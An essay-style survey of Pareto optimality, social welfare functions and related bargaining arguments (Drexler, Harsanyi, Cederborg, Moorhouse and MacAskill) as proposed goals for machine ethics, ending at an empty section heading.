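# Pareto-optimal human flourishing as a goal for machine ethics

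## What Pareto optimality says and how it entered machine ethics

Pareto-optimal human flourishing is a proposed goal for artificial intelligence. A system with this goal would aim for outcomes in which no person's life could go better without someone else's going worse. This test comes from welfare economics, which studies what is good for a society and its members, and is named after the Italian engineer and economist Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923). In ethics, flourishing means how well a person's life goes as a whole, and most accounts give it several dimensions, such as health, meaning and relationships. Welfare is a more general term for whatever is good for a person, whichever theory of that good one accepts.

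The proposal belongs to machine ethics, which *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, 2009) describes as the part of AI research that tries to ensure that artificial agents themselves behave ethically. The older ethics of technology dealt mostly with how humans use machines. The paper reports agreement that Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics were not a sufficient basis for machine ethics, but little agreement on a replacement. The candidates it lists include the Golden Rule, virtue ethics, Kant's categorical imperative, utilitarianism, and evolutionary algorithms that would select the most moral agents from a population. A criterion that people of very different moral views could accept is clearly attractive in a field so divided.

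### Four policies and three persons

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. An outcome is Pareto-optimal when no feasible Pareto improvement on it remains, and the Pareto frontier is the set of all feasible Pareto-optimal outcomes. Suppose that an AI system must choose among four policies, and that a number measures the flourishing of each of three persons under each policy:

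| Policy | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Sum | Product | Lowest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 125 | 5 |
| Q | 10 | 7 | 2 | 19 | 140 | 2 |
| R | 8 | 5 | 4 | 17 | 160 | 4 |
| S | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 | 100 | 4 |

P dominates S because Person 2 has one more point under P and the other two have the same under both. No policy dominates P, Q or R. A move from Q to R, for example, would raise Person 3 from 2 to 4 but lower Persons 1 and 2 by two points each. So P, Q and R are Pareto-optimal and S is not. The definition considers only feasible alternatives, so if P turned out to be impossible, S would become Pareto-optimal, even though nobody's life under S would have changed.

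The Pareto principle, by contrast, is a rule for ranking pairs of outcomes. Its weak form, which economists also call unanimity, requires the collective ranking to place A above B if everyone prefers A to B. The strong form places A above B whenever at least one person is better off in A and nobody is worse off. The example relies on the strong form because persons 1 and 3 do equally well under P and S. Assuming people prefer the policies under which they flourish more, not everyone prefers P, so the weak form doesn't rank the two.

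Q is Pareto-optimal and S is not, but neither form of the Pareto principle implies that Q is better than S. Person 3 has 5 under S and only 2 under Q, so moving from S to Q is not a Pareto improvement. If the world is at S and a designer instructs a system to find "a Pareto-optimal outcome", that instruction permits the system to move to Q, which takes away more than half of what Person 3 has.

The principle can leave two outcomes unranked without implying that they are equally good. Frontline's *Recognition of complexity leads to humane solutions* describes economists who ruled out all comparisons between persons and were left with the view that all Pareto-optimal states are equally good. That view goes beyond the principle. If P and Q were equally good, then S, which is worse than P, would also have to be worse than Q, but the principle does not rank S below Q.

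To choose among P, Q and R, a designer needs a further rule, usually a social welfare function, which combines everyone's welfare levels into one score for each outcome. Q has the highest sum, with 19 against 17 for R and 15 for P. R has the highest Nash product, which multiplies the levels, with 160 against 140 for Q and 125 for P. P is best under maximin, which ranks outcomes by the welfare of the worst-off person. Three people who all accept the Pareto criterion could therefore recommend three different policies.

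Rosenfeld and Xu (2025), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, accordingly treat efficiency as the problem of reaching some Pareto-optimal state, and equity as the problem of deciding which of these states is preferable. Their social welfare function multiplies each person's utility (a numerical measure of how well the person does) by a weight that a planner chooses, and averages the results over the population. With a weight of 1 for everyone, the function favours Q in the table. With 2.5 for Person 3 and 1 for the others, it favours R. Equal weights are also a choice, and Rosenfeld and Xu point out that this choice is often implicit in machine learning, because a model trained for accuracy maximises an unweighted average. They imagine a school that trains a model to predict which students will pass their final exam if they receive extra help, and uses the predictions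 to decide whom to help. The school gets as many successes as it can, but it has not considered which students get the help, or how much each of them would gain from passing.

### Combining persons and combining values

The numbers could just as well measure different values as the welfare of different people. If the three columns were liberty, knowledge and fairness, P would still dominate S, and P, Q and R would still make up the frontier.

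*The Standard of Living* (Sen, 1985) sets out the structure that the two problems share. Sen argued that any evaluation involves asking which things have value and how valuable each of them is. Some rankings require only an answer to the first question. If one way of living has more of some valued thing than another, and no less of any, it is the higher standard of living. Sen called this the "dominance partial ordering" and noted that the Pareto principle uses the same reasoning, with individual utilities as the valued things. The ordering is partial because it doesn't rank two options when each has more of some valued thing than the other. To rank those, somebody has to judge the relative importance of the valued things.

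The mathematics is the same for trade-offs within one life and trade-offs between people, but the ethics differs. When the conflicting values all belong to one life, the person who bears the loss also enjoys the gain and can judge whether the exchange is worth it, as when someone gives up evenings with friends to train for a marathon. When the system moves from R to Q, Person 3 loses two points while Persons 1 and 2 gain two each, so a judgment that the exchange was worth it would have to come from outside all three lives.

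Writing about AI sometimes treats the two problems as one. Tshilidzi Marwala's 2024 article for the United Nations University, *‘Greatest Good’ Exists Not at the Extremes*, first defines the Pareto frontier as the condition in which no individual can gain without harm to another. It then applies the term to trade-offs between goals: cheap solar energy against profit, fast thinking against accurate thinking and, for a driverless car, efficiency against safety. A frontier between efficiency and safety does not show who is riding in the car and who is crossing the road. Marwala concludes that the greatest good lies in the middle ground, but this does not follow on either reading, since Q, the most unequal policy in the table, is as Pareto-optimal as P.

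The distinction is hard to avoid with flourishing, which raises both problems at once. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026), which proposes a way to measure the success of AI, handles them in two steps. One function combines six dimensions, including physical and emotional well-being, into a flourishing score for each individual. An aggregate function then combines the individual scores, and can be adjusted to penalise inequality.

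The order of these steps matters, and so does the formula used in the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* gives an example with two people and two attributes, such as income and health. In one distribution, Ann has (1, 1) and Bob has (2, 2). In the other, Ann has (1, 2) and Bob has (2, 1). An index calculated from income across the population, then health across the population, has the same value for both distributions, since in both cases one person has 1 and the other has 2 of each attribute. An index calculated first from each person's whole situation can reflect the fact that all the disadvantage falls on Ann in the first distribution.

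What the Pareto principle implies here depends on how each person's attributes combine into an overall level of flourishing. If the attributes substitute perfectly for one another, only their sum matters. Ann and Bob then have levels of 2 and 4 in the first distribution and 3 and 3 in the second, so the principle does not rank the two. If no substitution is possible, a life goes only as well as its worst attribute. The levels are then 1 and 2 in the first distribution and 1 and 1 in the second, so the first is a Pareto improvement on the second. Unless a change improves some part of someone's life and worsens no part of anyone's, judging whether it is a Pareto improvement in flourishing requires first deciding how far better health, for example, makes up for lost income.

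### From welfare economics to artificial agents

Economists came to rely on the Pareto criterion because of a dispute about measurement. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins objected to the utilitarian practice of adding up people's satisfactions. He argued that no empirical test could support an interpersonal comparison, which is a judgment that one person's satisfaction is larger than another's. Econlib's *The Poverty of Social Choice* explains that the Pareto criterion survived this critique because unanimity requires neither interpersonal comparisons nor a numerical measure of happiness. Suppose that the scale for Person 3 in the table was wrong and that all of Person 3's scores should be ten times higher. P still dominates S, and P, Q and R are still Pareto-optimal. But the totals are now 60 for P, 53 for R and 37 for Q, so Q, which had the highest total, now has the lowest.

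This independence is very useful to designers of AI, who would otherwise have to build a common scale for the welfare of everyone the system affects. The criterion also seems uncontroversial. *Equity and the Pareto Principle* quotes Sean Ingham's remark that economists typically find Pareto-optimality "indisputable", but also reports a reviewer's objection that the principle concerns efficiency and has nothing to do with equitable allocation or normative merit. If the reviewer is right, the agreement among economists supports using the principle in ethics less than it seems to. Sen accepts dominance reasoning, but he thinks the Pareto principle would be beyond dispute only if individual utilities were all that mattered in ranking social states, and he has argued that other features of those states may matter in their own right.

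Writers on machine ethics recognised early that the difficulty of comparing welfare between people is one obstacle to building a machine that maximises it. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, test moral theories by imagining an enormously powerful genie that carries out any theory to the letter. A genie told to maximise pleasure might fill the universe with tiny minds, each repeating one intensely pleasant experience. A genie told to satisfy human desires as fully as possible might rewire everyone to want only to lie on the ground, partly because one person's desires would then no longer thwart another's. Muehlhauser and Helm also list the difficulty of interpersonal comparisons and the odd implications of some methods of aggregation as concerns. A rule that permits only Pareto improvements would avoid the comparisons. It would still allow the rewiring,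 because everyone's desires would be better satisfied afterwards, so the quality of its results depends on the measure of welfare that the designer supplies.

Conflicts between people also arise for much weaker machines. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022), in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, mention a smart-home agent that must decide when to turn on the heating for residents with different preferences. They reviewed 60 works on ethical principles in computing and sorted them under twelve principles. The list includes utilitarianism, maximin and envy-freeness (a division is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share), but not Pareto optimality. They observe that whichever principle a designer prefers, the designer must first define the good it is meant to promote.

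Andrew Critch's *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) makes Pareto optimality the design criterion for a machine that serves several parties with different beliefs and goals. Critch proves that, over time, any Pareto-optimal policy for such a machine must tend to give priority to the goals of whichever party's beliefs better predict what the machine observes. If Alice and Bob disagree about what the machine will see, each expects to gain from a bet that shifts the machine's priorities towards whoever proves right, so a policy without that bet is not Pareto-optimal. The party with the poorer forecasts may well end up with a machine that works mostly for someone else. The policy still meets the Pareto criterion, which is applied to the parties' expectations when they chose it, and at that point both expected to be better off.

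Besides leaving the frontier unranked, the criterion supports few changes where resources are limited, because few leave every person at least as well off as before. Rosenfeld and Xu argue that machine learning in social settings always allocates some limited resource, such as loans, jobs or correct predictions. Designers therefore still face the question of how anyone can reach sound judgments about a society as a whole when its members' preferences and predicaments are so diverse, which Sen (1999) says in his Nobel lecture motivates the whole theory of social choice.

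Pareto-optimal human flourishing has no single founding text as a goal for machine ethics. It comes from several proposals, some of which contribute the Pareto criterion and others the emphasis on flourishing. Supporters and critics hold five main positions. Some, including Drexler (2018) in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, want AI to serve futures that more or less everyone would strongly prefer. If the world now stands at S, a move to P is the only change of policy that leaves nobody worse off. Those who follow the economist John Harsanyi would maximise a weighted sum of everyone's welfare, which with equal weights means choosing Q. Defenders of priority for the worse off would accept a smaller total to help those who have least, and the strictest of them, who apply maximin, choose P. A fourth group would keep liberty, knowledge, fairness and other values separate, have the system work out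 the frontier, and let people choose a point on it. The critics reject a welfare-based Pareto criterion altogether, often because they think, like Sen, that welfare is not all that matters, or because they distrust what Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, calls the "optimizing mindset" of computer scientists and economists.

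## The case for aiming at futures in which everyone gains

Pareto improvements are rare while resources are scarce, but the engineer Eric Drexler argues that advanced AI could make them common. In a 2018 talk, he discussed strongly preferred futures. His 2024 essay returns to them and describes almost everyone as better off than today and almost no one as worse off.

The target of large gains for almost everyone is looser than a Pareto improvement because it allows a few people to lose, but stricter because the gains must be large. It also doesn't require reaching the Pareto frontier, since a world could be far better for everybody than the present one and still have room for further improvements.

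The "goal alignment" in Drexler's title means alignment among people, firms and states, rather than between a machine and its designers. He expects AI to automate research and development and then most production, so that total resources could grow a thousandfold within the planning horizon of today's decision-makers. At the world economy's usual growth rate, which he puts at about 3.5% a year, that would take two centuries.

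### Two parties and a thousandfold gain

Drexler's model has two parties who divide a stock of resources, starting with half a unit each. He measures utility by the logarithm of resources, so every doubling is worth the same. Going from $100,000 to $200,000, for example, adds as much utility as going from $100 million to $200 million. A party's gain is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its new holding to its old one. If the total grows to 1,000 units and the parties share equally, each has 500 units, a thousand times what it had, and gains ln 1000, or 6.91. The table compares this with growth of 50%, and with one party taking 90% of the new total.

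| Growth of the total | Gain from an equal share | Gain from taking 90% | Gain for the party with 10% | Risk of failure above which grabbing is worse than sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 50% | 0.41 | 0.99 | −1.20 | 59% |
| Thousandfold | 6.91 | 7.50 | 5.30 | 8% |

If the total grows by 50% and one party successfully grabs nine tenths of it, the other is left with 0.15 units, much less than the 0.5 it started with. If the total grows a thousandfold, the same grab leaves the other party with 100 units, far more than it started with. The larger growth also widens the range of divisions that hurt nobody, because each party needs only 0.05% of the total to avoid a loss, compared with a third after 50% growth.

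The last column adds the risk of conflict, assuming that a failed grab returns the grabber to where it started. "Greed brings risk", as Drexler put it, and a party that already expects to gain 6.91 by sharing would be risking that gain for little more. If failure would leave the grabber with a thousandth of its original holding, the threshold falls from 8% to about 4%.

The argument depends on risk more than it may seem to. With logarithmic utility, a 90% share gives ln 1.8, or 0.59, more utility than a 50% share, whatever the size of the total. So growth leaves the gain from greed unchanged but increases the amount at risk. Drexler thinks that the gain shrinks too, at least in people's eyes, an assumption that goes beyond logarithmic utility. He points out that someone who lives on $100,000 a year would be much keener to double that income than to double a windfall of $100 million. This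 seems right as psychology, but it applies to people who make one decision from where they now stand, and Drexler accepts that a series of small decisions would be different. Seventeen expansions of 50% also multiply the total by about a thousand, but parties who started out equal and settled only the first, without looking ahead, would face the incentives in the top row of the table.

People therefore have to see the abundance coming, which is why much of the talk is about politics. Drexler said in 2018 that serious policy discussion excluded such assumptions. He proposed that researchers use milder assumptions, which officials would find plausible, to work out agreements through unofficial diplomacy and contingency planning. Governments would then have an alternative to an arms race when AI forced them to reconsider. The policies would have to be acceptable to the US military, the Chinese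 Communist Party and billionaires, and make the rural poor well off. The philosopher William MacAskill is persuaded by the economic part of the case. In a footnote to *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), he credits Drexler with showing that, for most people, whether the abundance arrives at all matters much more than getting a larger share of it.

### Better off than what?

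Drexler measures gains from the current state, which includes the results of every past theft and conquest. In the talk, he described how AI could end poverty while preserving relative wealth. Billionaires would still be the richest and would build starships, while the global poor would still be the poorest but would have orbital spacecraft. He said he was serious, and a poor person today would have good reason to accept the offer.

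Suppose that one party holds 0.9 units because it robbed the other, which has 0.1. If both holdings grow a thousandfold, both parties gain 6.91 and the robber remains nine times as rich as its victim. This is a Pareto improvement on the current state, and so is an equal division of the 1,000 units, under which the robber gains 6.32 and the victim 8.52. If the total grew by only 50%, equal shares of 0.75 would leave the robber worse off than it is now. With enough growth, redress doesn't have to make anybody poorer than today, which removes one objection to redress but isn't a reason for it. Drexler speaks of a "reasonable division" and expects growth to reduce disputes between competing notions of fairness, but he doesn't choose between those notions.

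The present is also only one possible baseline. Another is a world without advanced AI. A young doctor whose skills lose their value might be richer in ten years than she is now, but poorer than she would have been in that world. A third baseline is what would happen if the parties failed to agree. In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill observe that any bargain depends sensitively on this outcome and on how much power each side has. Parties that would do well without a deal can demand more for agreeing to one. "Everyone gains" could refer to any of these baselines, so a designer who adopts the goal has to say which one the machine will use.

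### Winners who could compensate losers

Economists recognized long before AI that Pareto improvements are scarce. Their best-known response is the Kaldor-Hicks test, named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. A change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually do. If a new machine earns its owner $100 million and costs the workers it replaces $30 million in wages, the change passes, because the owner could pay the workers $30 million and keep $70 million. But it is a Pareto improvement only if the owner makes the payment, since otherwise the workers are $30 million worse off.

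In Drexler's model, any growth of the total passes this test, however the parties divide it. One of them could end up with 999.9 units and the other with 0.1, a fifth of what it had. The winner could make up the loss with less than a two-thousandth of its holding, so the change passes, but it is not a Pareto improvement unless the winner pays. Abundance therefore makes it possible for everyone to gain but does not guarantee it. The philosopher Toby Ord makes a related point in the discussion below MacAskill's essay, replying to a suggestion that well-functioning markets might be enough. Economic theory shows that markets without failures reach a Pareto-optimal outcome, but Ord notes that such an outcome could still leave billions of people in poverty. Markets can also reach much better outcomes if a government first redistributes wealth, but he says that most of the improvement then often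 comes from the transfer.

Generosity alone looks like a weak guarantee that the winners would share their gains. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate in the Forethought essay that the world's billionaires could draw about $800 billion a year from their wealth without reducing it, and that they give away around $50 billion, or 6% of that. Drexler relies mainly on prudence, arguing that parties would share because a grab would provoke resistance. The 8% threshold in the table supports his argument only when a party puts the risk that its grab would fail above that level, and a state or company whose AI systems ran both its economy and its army might well put it lower.

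Drexler replies that stable defence is possible even between parties with very unequal resources, so one actor's wealth need not threaten another's security. He defers the argument but calls the question central to whether his proposal can succeed. The problem is probably even harder than that suggests, because a perfect defence would protect the 0.5 units the weaker party already has but wouldn't give it any share of the other 999.

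### Goods that cannot grow and appetites that can

Some things people compete for, such as rank, cannot expand. If one person rises, another falls, however rich both become. Drexler concedes that people's concern for status limits how far their goals can align, but argues that great wealth softens the problem because large gaps can coexist with a high standard of living for all. He does not claim that wealth also softens the problem of power over others, which he says "remains problematic".

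In the two-party model, concern for status hardly threatens the claim that everyone could gain, but it does threaten the claim that everyone will find it prudent to let the others gain. Suppose each party cares about both its own holding and the ratio of that holding to its rival's, and gives the logarithms of the two equal weight. After thousandfold growth, the party with 10% gains 5.30 from its own resources and loses 2.20 through the ratio, so it still comes out well ahead. But the grabber now gains 9.69 instead of 7.50, and grabbing beats sharing unless the risk of failure exceeds 29%.

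Drexler's utility function could also fail at the levels of wealth he has in mind. He notes that some desires are satiable, which helps his case. But Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in the Forethought essay that once people have satisfied those desires, they will spend what remains on whatever they never tire of. This might be altruism, since helping twice as many people may seem twice as good, or it might be a wish for 2,000 years of bliss instead of 1,000, or for galaxies to own as collector's items. Someone whose utility is linear in resources gains 499.5 from an equal share of the 1,000 units and 899.5 from taking 90%. Trying to take 90% then has the higher expected utility unless the risk of failure exceeds about 44%. Both parties would still gain from an equal division, but an equal share would no longer be nearly as good as 90%.

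### Trade between moral views

People with different values can sometimes do much better by trading than by splitting resources evenly. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this moral trade. In one small example, Annie cares about recycling and Bob about litter, so Bob starts to recycle, Annie stops littering, and both think the world has improved. In a much larger example, most of society wants a pleasant and fairly familiar utopia, while a minority wants as much total welfare in the universe as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted, even if one had started with far less power.

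Trade matters so much to Moorhouse and MacAskill because they doubt that people will come to agree about morality. Today's moral views overlap on health, wealth and autonomy, partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Pareto improvements on the present are therefore likely to be plentiful while disease and poverty last. Once those are gone, someone who wants the most intense happiness and someone who wants people's preferences satisfied may need very different worlds. The early gains might also be comparatively small. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, suggests that the step from today's world to a common-sense utopia could be tiny compared with the step from there to the best feasible future.

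According to the Forethought essay, trade works well when the parties care about different places, discount the future at different rates, or have different attitudes to risk. It can also work when they would accept a hybrid. For example, a society of beings who are both blissful and wise could satisfy one group that values bliss and another that values wisdom. Trade does little for two groups whose values are linear in resources and who each want to turn all matter into one particular thing. Having similar values can even make trade harder. Two people who want everyone to worship different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

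Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he gives her resources. Bob may prefer to comply, but either way he would probably think the world worse than if Alice had never existed. An agreement can therefore be a Pareto improvement on the threatened outcome yet leave one party worse off than before the threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that, on many moral views, threats carried out with even a small fraction of future resources could destroy most of the future's value.

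The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing catastrophic conflict between AI systems, studies a partial remedy called safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to the parties' bargaining strategies that leave every party better off, whatever its original strategy was. They make conflict less harmful without shifting bargaining power or requiring the parties to agree on what is fair. But a party already committed to an incompatible strategy may be unable to adopt one.

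### People who want others to fare badly

Some people don't want everyone to gain. Suppose that one of Drexler's two parties is spiteful, and that each gain for its rival, measured on the logarithmic scale, hurts it twice as much as an equal gain of its own helps it. An equal division of the 1,000 units would then make the spiteful party worse off by its own standards. Some divisions would still benefit both parties, but all of them give the rival at most about 22 units. A rule that counts every preference and permits only Pareto improvements therefore gives the spiteful party a larger share because of its spite.

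Thomas Cederborg found a more extreme version of this problem in a variant of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the proposal that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. In the variant he examines in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, delegates representing individuals negotiate over what the AI will do. If they fail to agree, the AI obeys one person picked at random. *A list of core AI safety problems*, by a researcher who goes by Davidad, has a similar baseline. Davidad holds that developers must propose plans as close as possible to "fair Pareto improvements for all citizens". He would look for these plans using the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of everyone's gains over the baseline.

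Cederborg objected in the comments on that list with the case of a few fanatics who believe that all heretics deserve eternal torture and that everyone outside their group is a heretic. Each has only a minute chance of becoming the random dictator, but a powerful AI would be extremely good at hurting people. If the chance is one in a million and the torture is a hundred million times as bad as some ordinary misfortune, the expected harm equals a hundred such misfortunes. Everyone else would rather accept a very unpleasant bargain than run that risk, and they would concede more if the fanatics' wishes were crueller.

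A different baseline, such as the world without a powerful AI, rules out the torture, because its victims would be worse off than under the baseline. But it also lets the fanatics veto plans that help heretics. As Cederborg points out, even relieving a heretic of excruciating pain is not a Pareto improvement if somebody prefers that the heretic suffer. If every person is a heretic to someone, and those who object will accept nothing in exchange, no plan that helps anyone will be a Pareto improvement.

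Most fanatics evidently accept something in exchange, since they trade with heretics every day, but in a population of billions a strict Pareto rule fails if only a handful refuse. Drexler's "almost everyone" avoids the veto, but somebody must then decide whose objections to ignore, and could use that discretion against a minority with a legitimate grievance. If a designer measures flourishing instead of preferences, a neighbour's good health is no loss to the fanatic unless it damages the fanatic's own life. Cederborg proposes giving each person meaningful influence over whether the AI adopts preferences that refer to her. Others would disregard such preferences on grounds of individual rights, or give up the veto and maximise a weighted sum of welfare, in which many people's gains can outweigh one person's displeasure.

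## The case for maximising a weighted sum of everyone's welfare

A designer who wants many people's gains to outweigh one person's displeasure needs a rule for ranking outcomes about which people disagree. Critics in the Pareto tradition had discredited the utilitarian sum of satisfactions by the time John Harsanyi published *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* in 1955. The economist Abram Bergson had suggested replacing the sum with a social welfare function whose form each person would choose according to their own ethical or political values. Harsanyi argued that the choice is much narrower, because anyone who accepts a weak-looking unanimity condition and a standard account of rational choice under risk has to rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

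### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem is about lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. It assumes that every person ranks lotteries by expected utility: the person gives each outcome a number, multiplies it by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. Society, or a planner acting for it, does the same with a utility function of its own, and everyone uses the same probabilities. Finally, if every person is indifferent between two lotteries, society must be indifferent too. This condition applies the Pareto principle ex ante, to what people expect before they know the outcome, and not ex post, to the outcome itself. It follows that society's utility has the form

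U = c + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

where u₁ to uₙ are the individuals' utilities, the w's are fixed weights and c is a constant.

The proof represents each lottery as a list of the expected utilities it gives to each person. Everyone is indifferent between two lotteries with the same list, so society must value them equally, and its valuation can depend only on the list. If a coin toss decides which of two lotteries people will face, each person's expected utility is the average of what the two lotteries offer, and so is society's. The function from lists to social values must therefore preserve averages, including the weighted averages that biased coins produce, and only functions of the form above do that. *Measure of Morality* (2025) adds the strong Pareto principle and assumes that some social state exists for every combination of utility levels, which together imply that every weight is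 positive.

The premises prevent society from adding a bonus for equality. Suppose society assigns a value of 10 to an outcome that gives two people utilities of 10 and 0, written (10,0), and the same value to (0,10). A coin flip between the two outcomes is also worth 10 to society, and gives each person an expected utility of 5. Both people are indifferent between that flip and a certain outcome of (5,5), so society must value (5,5) at 10 as well.

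*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that a planner who violates the Pareto condition only slightly still ends up with a rule close to a weighted sum.

The theorem does not determine how large the weights should be. In the earlier example of four policies, raising Person 3's weight from 1 to 2.5 changed the choice from Q to R, and raising it to 4 changes the choice to P (5, 5, 5). S (5, 4, 5) is the only policy that cannot have the highest weighted sum when all the weights are positive. Someone who accepts every premise can therefore defend any policy on the frontier in this example.

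*Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) explains that no theorem of this kind could guarantee equal weights without first giving meaning to the scale of each person's utility. For example, multiplying all of Person 3's utilities by ten and dividing Person 3's weight by ten doesn't change how the weighted sum ranks outcomes. Harsanyi's separate argument for equal weights, quoted in the essay *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, is that a rational person with the same chance of ending up in anyone's place would choose the outcome with the highest average utility, which counts everyone equally. But averaging requires putting everyone's utilities on one scale, so the argument needs some independent way to fix the units.

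### The geometry of weighted sums

Maximising a weighted sum appeals to designers because the result is always Pareto-optimal as long as every weight is positive. With two people, each outcome is a point on a graph, with Person 1's utility on the horizontal axis and Person 2's on the vertical. Points with the same weighted sum lie on a downward-sloping straight line, and the ratio of the weights sets its slope. To maximise the sum, a machine moves the line up and to the right until it touches the last feasible point. Any Pareto improvement on that point would lie beyond the line, where nothing is feasible. The machine can therefore find a point on the Pareto frontier without mapping the rest of it.

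The weights have to be positive. If Person 2 has a weight of zero, the line is vertical and touches both (10,0) and (10,5). The machine might choose (10,0), although (10,5) is better for Person 2 and no worse for Person 1.

A Pareto-optimal outcome need not maximise any weighted sum. Suppose the only feasible outcomes are (10,0), (0,10) and (4,4). None is a Pareto improvement on another, so all three are Pareto-optimal. If Person 1's weight is r and Person 2's is 1 − r, the scores are 10r, 10(1 − r) and 4. At least one of the unequal outcomes always scores 5 or more, so no weights select (4,4). On the graph, (4,4) lies in a dent in the frontier, below the straight line that joins the other two points. Other rules can select it. The Nash product, for example, gives (4,4) a score of 16 and the others 0.

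A coin flip between (10,0) and (0,10) gives each person an expected 5, which is better ex ante than a certain 4, so (4,4) stops being Pareto-optimal once flips are feasible. Ex post, the loser has nothing and would have been better off with 4. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, build such randomising into their model. Because their machine may choose between policies at random before it starts, every average of two feasible pairs of expectations is also feasible, and the feasible set has no dents. They conclude that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximises some weighted sum of expected utilities. Since they allow weights of zero, this is strictly true only if "Pareto-optimal" means that no other policy is better for everyone.

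The distinction matters less when the machine makes many decisions for the same people. If it flips a fair coin a thousand times for two people, with 10 for the winner each time, both will almost certainly average more than 4. If it flips once to decide who gets a transplant, the loser gets 0, even though both people had an expectation of 5.

### Fair lotteries and equal outcomes

With equal weights, a certain (10,0), a coin flip between (10,0) and (0,10), and a certain (5,5) all have the same sum. Many people would rank (5,5) first, the coin flip second and the certain (10,0) last. Preferring (5,5) to the coin flip conflicts with one premise of the theorem, and preferring the coin flip to the certain (10,0) conflicts with another.

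In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond defended preferring the flip to (10,0). If two people have equal claims to something that only one can have, a flip at least gives both a chance. But a society that maximises expected utility and ranks (10,0) and (0,10) equally can't rank a gamble between them above either. Diamond therefore rejected the assumption that society should maximise expected utility. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) lists his paper among the responses to Harsanyi about distributional equity.

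Defenders of the theorem can reply that fairness belongs in the description of the outcome. Being passed over is a different outcome from losing a fair draw, and may well be worse for Person 2. They can also point out that after the coin lands in Person 1's favour, Diamond's planner again has to choose between giving Person 1 the prize and flipping the coin. If it always prefers to flip, nobody ever gets the prize. To stop, it has to treat the earlier flip as relevant, so it too must describe outcomes partly by their history. I think this is the right way to handle fair lotteries, but a designer then has to measure how much unfair treatment harms a person.

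The preference for (5,5) over the flip is harder to accommodate. Both people are indifferent between the two, so anyone who ranks (5,5) higher has to reject the ex ante Pareto condition. Defenders of equality often reject it because they think the gap between 10 and 0 matters even if neither person minded taking the risk.

### Whether these utilities measure welfare

Another objection is that the theorem is mathematically correct but its result is not utilitarianism. The utilities in the theorem represent how people rank gambles. Suppose two cautious people each have a utility equal to the square root of their welfare. Outcome A gives them welfare levels of 100 and 0, and outcome B gives them 36 each. A has the higher total welfare (100 to 72), but B has the higher total utility (12 to 10). B is therefore better according to Harsanyi's formula with equal weights, while a utilitarian who adds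 up welfare would choose A.

Amartya Sen raised this objection and John Weymark formalised it. They claimed, as Weymark (2005) puts it in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, that expected utility theory is ordinal, meaning its numbers only represent rankings, whereas utilitarianism needs numbers that measure the size of gains and losses. The objection applies equally to Harsanyi's argument from an equal chance of being anyone. Weymark has since accepted that John Broome and Mathias Risse identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen ignored, but he doesn't think it rescues Harsanyi's conclusion.

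The philosopher Hilary Greaves defends Harsanyi in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. She denies that "well-being" already has a precise quantitative meaning that these utilities could fail to match. On her view, the example of the two cautious people assumes too much by giving them welfare levels of 100 and 36, because nobody has said what makes one life better than the other by exactly that amount.

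Her reply is less helpful to a designer who has already defined a scale. An index that combines health, relationships and meaning into a flourishing score has quantitative content by construction. Harsanyi's theorem supports adding up those scores only if the expected score is also the right measure of how good a risky prospect is for a person. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* follows Broome in restating the theorem in terms of what is good for people instead of what they prefer, which suits flourishing better, but the restated theorem would still need that assumption about risk.

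### The utility monster

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being that gets far more utility from resources than anyone else loses by giving them up. Suppose we divide 100 units of resources between the monster and ten people. The monster gains 10 points of utility from each unit it receives, while a person gains 1. With equal weights, the sum is highest when the monster gets everything and the ten people get nothing, and this division is Pareto-optimal.

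Real people gain less welfare from each extra unit of resources as they become richer, which makes the result less extreme. If each person's utility is the logarithm of their resources, and the monster's is ten times the logarithm, the sum is highest when the monster has 50 units and the others have 5 each. The monster still gets ten times as much as anybody else, but everyone gets a share.

A designer could also give the monster a smaller weight, as the theorem allows. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) mentions a version, due to Florian Brandl, that rescales everyone's utility to run from 0 to 1. This removes the monster's advantage in the original example, but it would also remove advantages that ought to count. If the only choice is who gets a painkiller, a patient in agony and a patient with a mild headache would both gain 1.

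Utilitarians can also accept the conclusion and point to cases where it looks humane. Parents often spend far more on a severely ill child than on the child's healthy siblings, because the money does more good there. But the ill child is already worse off than the siblings. Nozick's monster might already be much better off than the people who lose out to it, and its gains would still count just as much in the sum.

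### Principals who expect different things

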